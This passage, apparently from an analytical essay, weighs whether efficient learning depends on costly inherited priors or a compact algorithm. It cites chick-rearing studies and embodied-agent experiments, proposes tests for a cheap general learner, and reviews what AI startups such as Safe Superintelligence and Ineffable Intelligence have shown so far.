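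Neither account clearly predicted this. If chicks relied on elaborate inherited knowledge of objects, a network without it should have needed more data. If they had a much better learning rule, a network with an ordinary rule should have done worse. The network apparently needed only one short assumption, that what an animal sees usually changes smoothly.

Chicks seem to make a similar assumption. In *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience With Temporally Smooth Objects*, Wood and Wood (2018) raised some chicks with an object whose views did not follow one another smoothly, and those chicks were worse than the others at telling objects apart and at recognising them from new angles. A prior can evidently be valuable, short and easy for researchers to rediscover.

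But the networks had help that the chicks did not. To find out what a network had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its output with labelled examples. A chick has to use what it sees to choose where to walk, without any labels.

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) removes this advantage. The team put reinforcement learning agents with built-in curiosity in a virtual chamber, where they had to learn to see and move at the same time. The agents came to prefer the object they grew up with, much as chicks do. But they tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, whereas almost all the chicks also recognised it from new ones.

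A commenter in the discussion with Byrnes suggests that people learn efficiently partly because they can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes. Pak and colleagues' agents could also choose what to look at, so this freedom alone does not explain the chicks' advantage over them.

A follow-up experiment could give some agents a chick's inherited tendencies, such as its drive to stay near one object, and give others a new general learning rule. If the tendencies closed the gap between the agents and chicks but the learning rule did not, the costly-prior account would gain some support, particularly if the team had needed a long search to get the tendencies right. If a short rule closed the gap and also helped with tasks unrelated to chicks, the compact-algorithm account would gain more support.

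### A cheap learner that starts from scratch

The most informative test of a machine would give one learner many unrelated skills to learn. The developers would have to fix its design before knowing which skills the examiners would choose. The learner would start from random weights, with no text written by a language model in its training data and no reward designed for each skill. Its whole training would have to stay within Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

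The skills might include a board game, a spoken language and the control of an unfamiliar robot. Byrnes notes that a person operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot can improve rapidly within a few hours, without any redesign of their brain. No known artificial learner passes a test like this. AlphaZero's method works for several board games, but each game needs its own long training run.

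The developers would also have to report how they found the design. Suppose the final training run used only 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but the developers had used 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to test earlier versions. The search would then have used 50,000 times as much compute as the final run, and the result would support the costly-prior account even if the design were short. If a few researchers had instead found the design in a small number of trials, the result would be very strong evidence for the compact-algorithm account.

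If a learner succeeded, researchers would also need to check that it had not simply been given helpful assumptions about the test. Such assumptions can help even with abstract puzzles. The same commenter cites *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, a paper about a well-known set of coloured-grid puzzles, as evidence that human priors affect tests of this kind.

Researchers could test whether a new learner's efficiency is general or comes from assumptions about games by removing familiar structure, as Dubey and colleagues did with people playing a video game. Suppose the new learner needs 1,000 attempts to master an ordinary game and a standard one needs 100,000. The researchers then scramble the pictures, the controls and the direction of gravity, and the standard learner still needs 100,000. If the new learner now needs 2,000 attempts, it is still 50 times as efficient, so most of its advantage must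 be general. If it needs 80,000, most of its advantage came from assumptions about games.

The scrambling should go in stages, because a standard learner also has priors. Knoche notes that the curiosity-driven agent in Dubey and colleagues' study was hardly affected by most changes but slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike. In a world with no regularities, every learner would do equally badly.

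### Whether the gains need scale or old weights

Researchers could measure a new learner's advantage at several amounts of computation. Byrnes's forecast requires a large advantage by about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If the advantage appeared only in far larger runs, as much of the Transformer's did, that would be evidence against a breakthrough on a few chips. It would be only slight evidence against the compact-algorithm account, because the Transformer is itself a short idea.

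Starting the learner from a pretrained model would test whether developers can reuse existing priors. Faster learning of new skills would suggest more gradual progress, while slower learning would support Byrnes's view that brain-like AI has to start from scratch.

### What the companies betting on better learning have shown

Several new companies are trying to build AI that learns more efficiently or doesn't depend on imitating human text. Investors have been generous:

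- Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, has raised about $8 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).
- Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*.
- AMI Labs, the company of the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March, according to the same article.
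- Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company, raised $1.1 billion in its first round, according to Aesop Academy (2026).

That is more than $11 billion, but it is evidence about investors' hopes and not about learning algorithms. The companies have shown much less.

In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an investor's claim that Safe Superintelligence was days away from a launch, along with speculation that its model could update its weights while reading. By 14 November, the company had released no model, product, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026). A model that retained what it read would be important evidence, but so far there is only a rumour of one.

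Flapping Airplanes has the aim most relevant to the comparison between the child and the language model. The Decoder reports the company's estimate that people are 100,000 to a million times as data-efficient as current models, and that it is prepared to replace gradient descent. It has no product, and the work its founders described in October was more modest. They are writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and one of them said that even 10 percent more performance per chip would be very valuable. That would be a useful improvement of the kind that adds to a trend, but it would not reduce the amount of data a model needs.

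AMI Labs works on world models, which predict the results of actions. French Tech Journal (2026) describes a paper whose five authors all list AMI as their employer. The system in the paper stacks several models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. People also seem to plan in large steps before working out the details, and one of Knoche's commenters thinks this ability is crucial to learning from little experience.

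LeWorldModel, an earlier system by LeCun and collaborators at Mila and Meta, has about 15 million parameters. It plans 48 times as fast as alternatives built on large pretrained models, according to French Tech Journal. It therefore needs less computation to plan, and it suggests that some useful world models can be very small. It doesn't show that one learner can acquire many unrelated skills from little data.

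Ineffable Intelligence has made the clearest bet that AI can do without borrowed priors. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, describes its plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The company has not yet demonstrated the superlearner it aims to build.

Two of these companies also expect to need a lot of computation. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence plans to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, and Sutskever has said its research is worth scaling up. NVIDIA is working with Ineffable on infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence against a breakthrough on a gaming GPU, because researchers with an algorithm that needs little computation might still want many chips to run more experiments.

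The lack of results should change opinions very little. Most of these companies are young, and a secretive one would probably stay silent whether or not it had found something. FutureSearch gives a 42 percent chance that Safe Superintelligence will show nothing publicly before the end of 2028. A company could therefore have decisive evidence well before outsiders see it.

### The tests compared

The timing of evidence matters as much as its strength. Experiments on brains can provide evidence years before a breakthrough, but so far they mostly concern how long the design is. A general learner that needs little compute would be much stronger evidence about how hard the design is to find, but on Byrnes's forecast, superintelligence might follow within two years.

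| Observation | Account it favours | Made yet? | Before a breakthrough, or only with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found the brain's algorithm | Costly-prior, slightly | Yes | Before |
| Auditory cortex learns to process vision | Compact-algorithm, slightly | Yes, in ferrets | Before |
| Cortical areas learn badly with each other's settings | Costly-prior, if the settings are also hard to find | No | Before |
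| Networks match chicks when trained on the same views | Neither; existing methods are enough for this task | Yes, with a classifier trained on labels | Before |
| A short general rule brings acting agents up to the level of chicks | Compact-algorithm, more strongly if the rule helps elsewhere | No | Probably before |
| Only inherited tendencies that took a long search bring agents up to that level | Costly-prior | No | Probably before |
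| A cheap learner, found with little search, acquires unrelated skills from scratch | Compact-algorithm, very strongly | No | Probably only with it |
| The learner keeps its advantage when familiar structure is gone | Compact-algorithm | No, because no such learner exists | Shortly before, if early versions work |
| A new learner's gains appear only in very large runs | Neither strongly; counts against a small group | For Transformers, in part | Before, if developers test at several scales |
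| Pretrained weights help a brain-like learner acquire new skills | Costly-prior, moderately; progress would be more gradual | Only for designs close to existing ones | Before, if early versions work |
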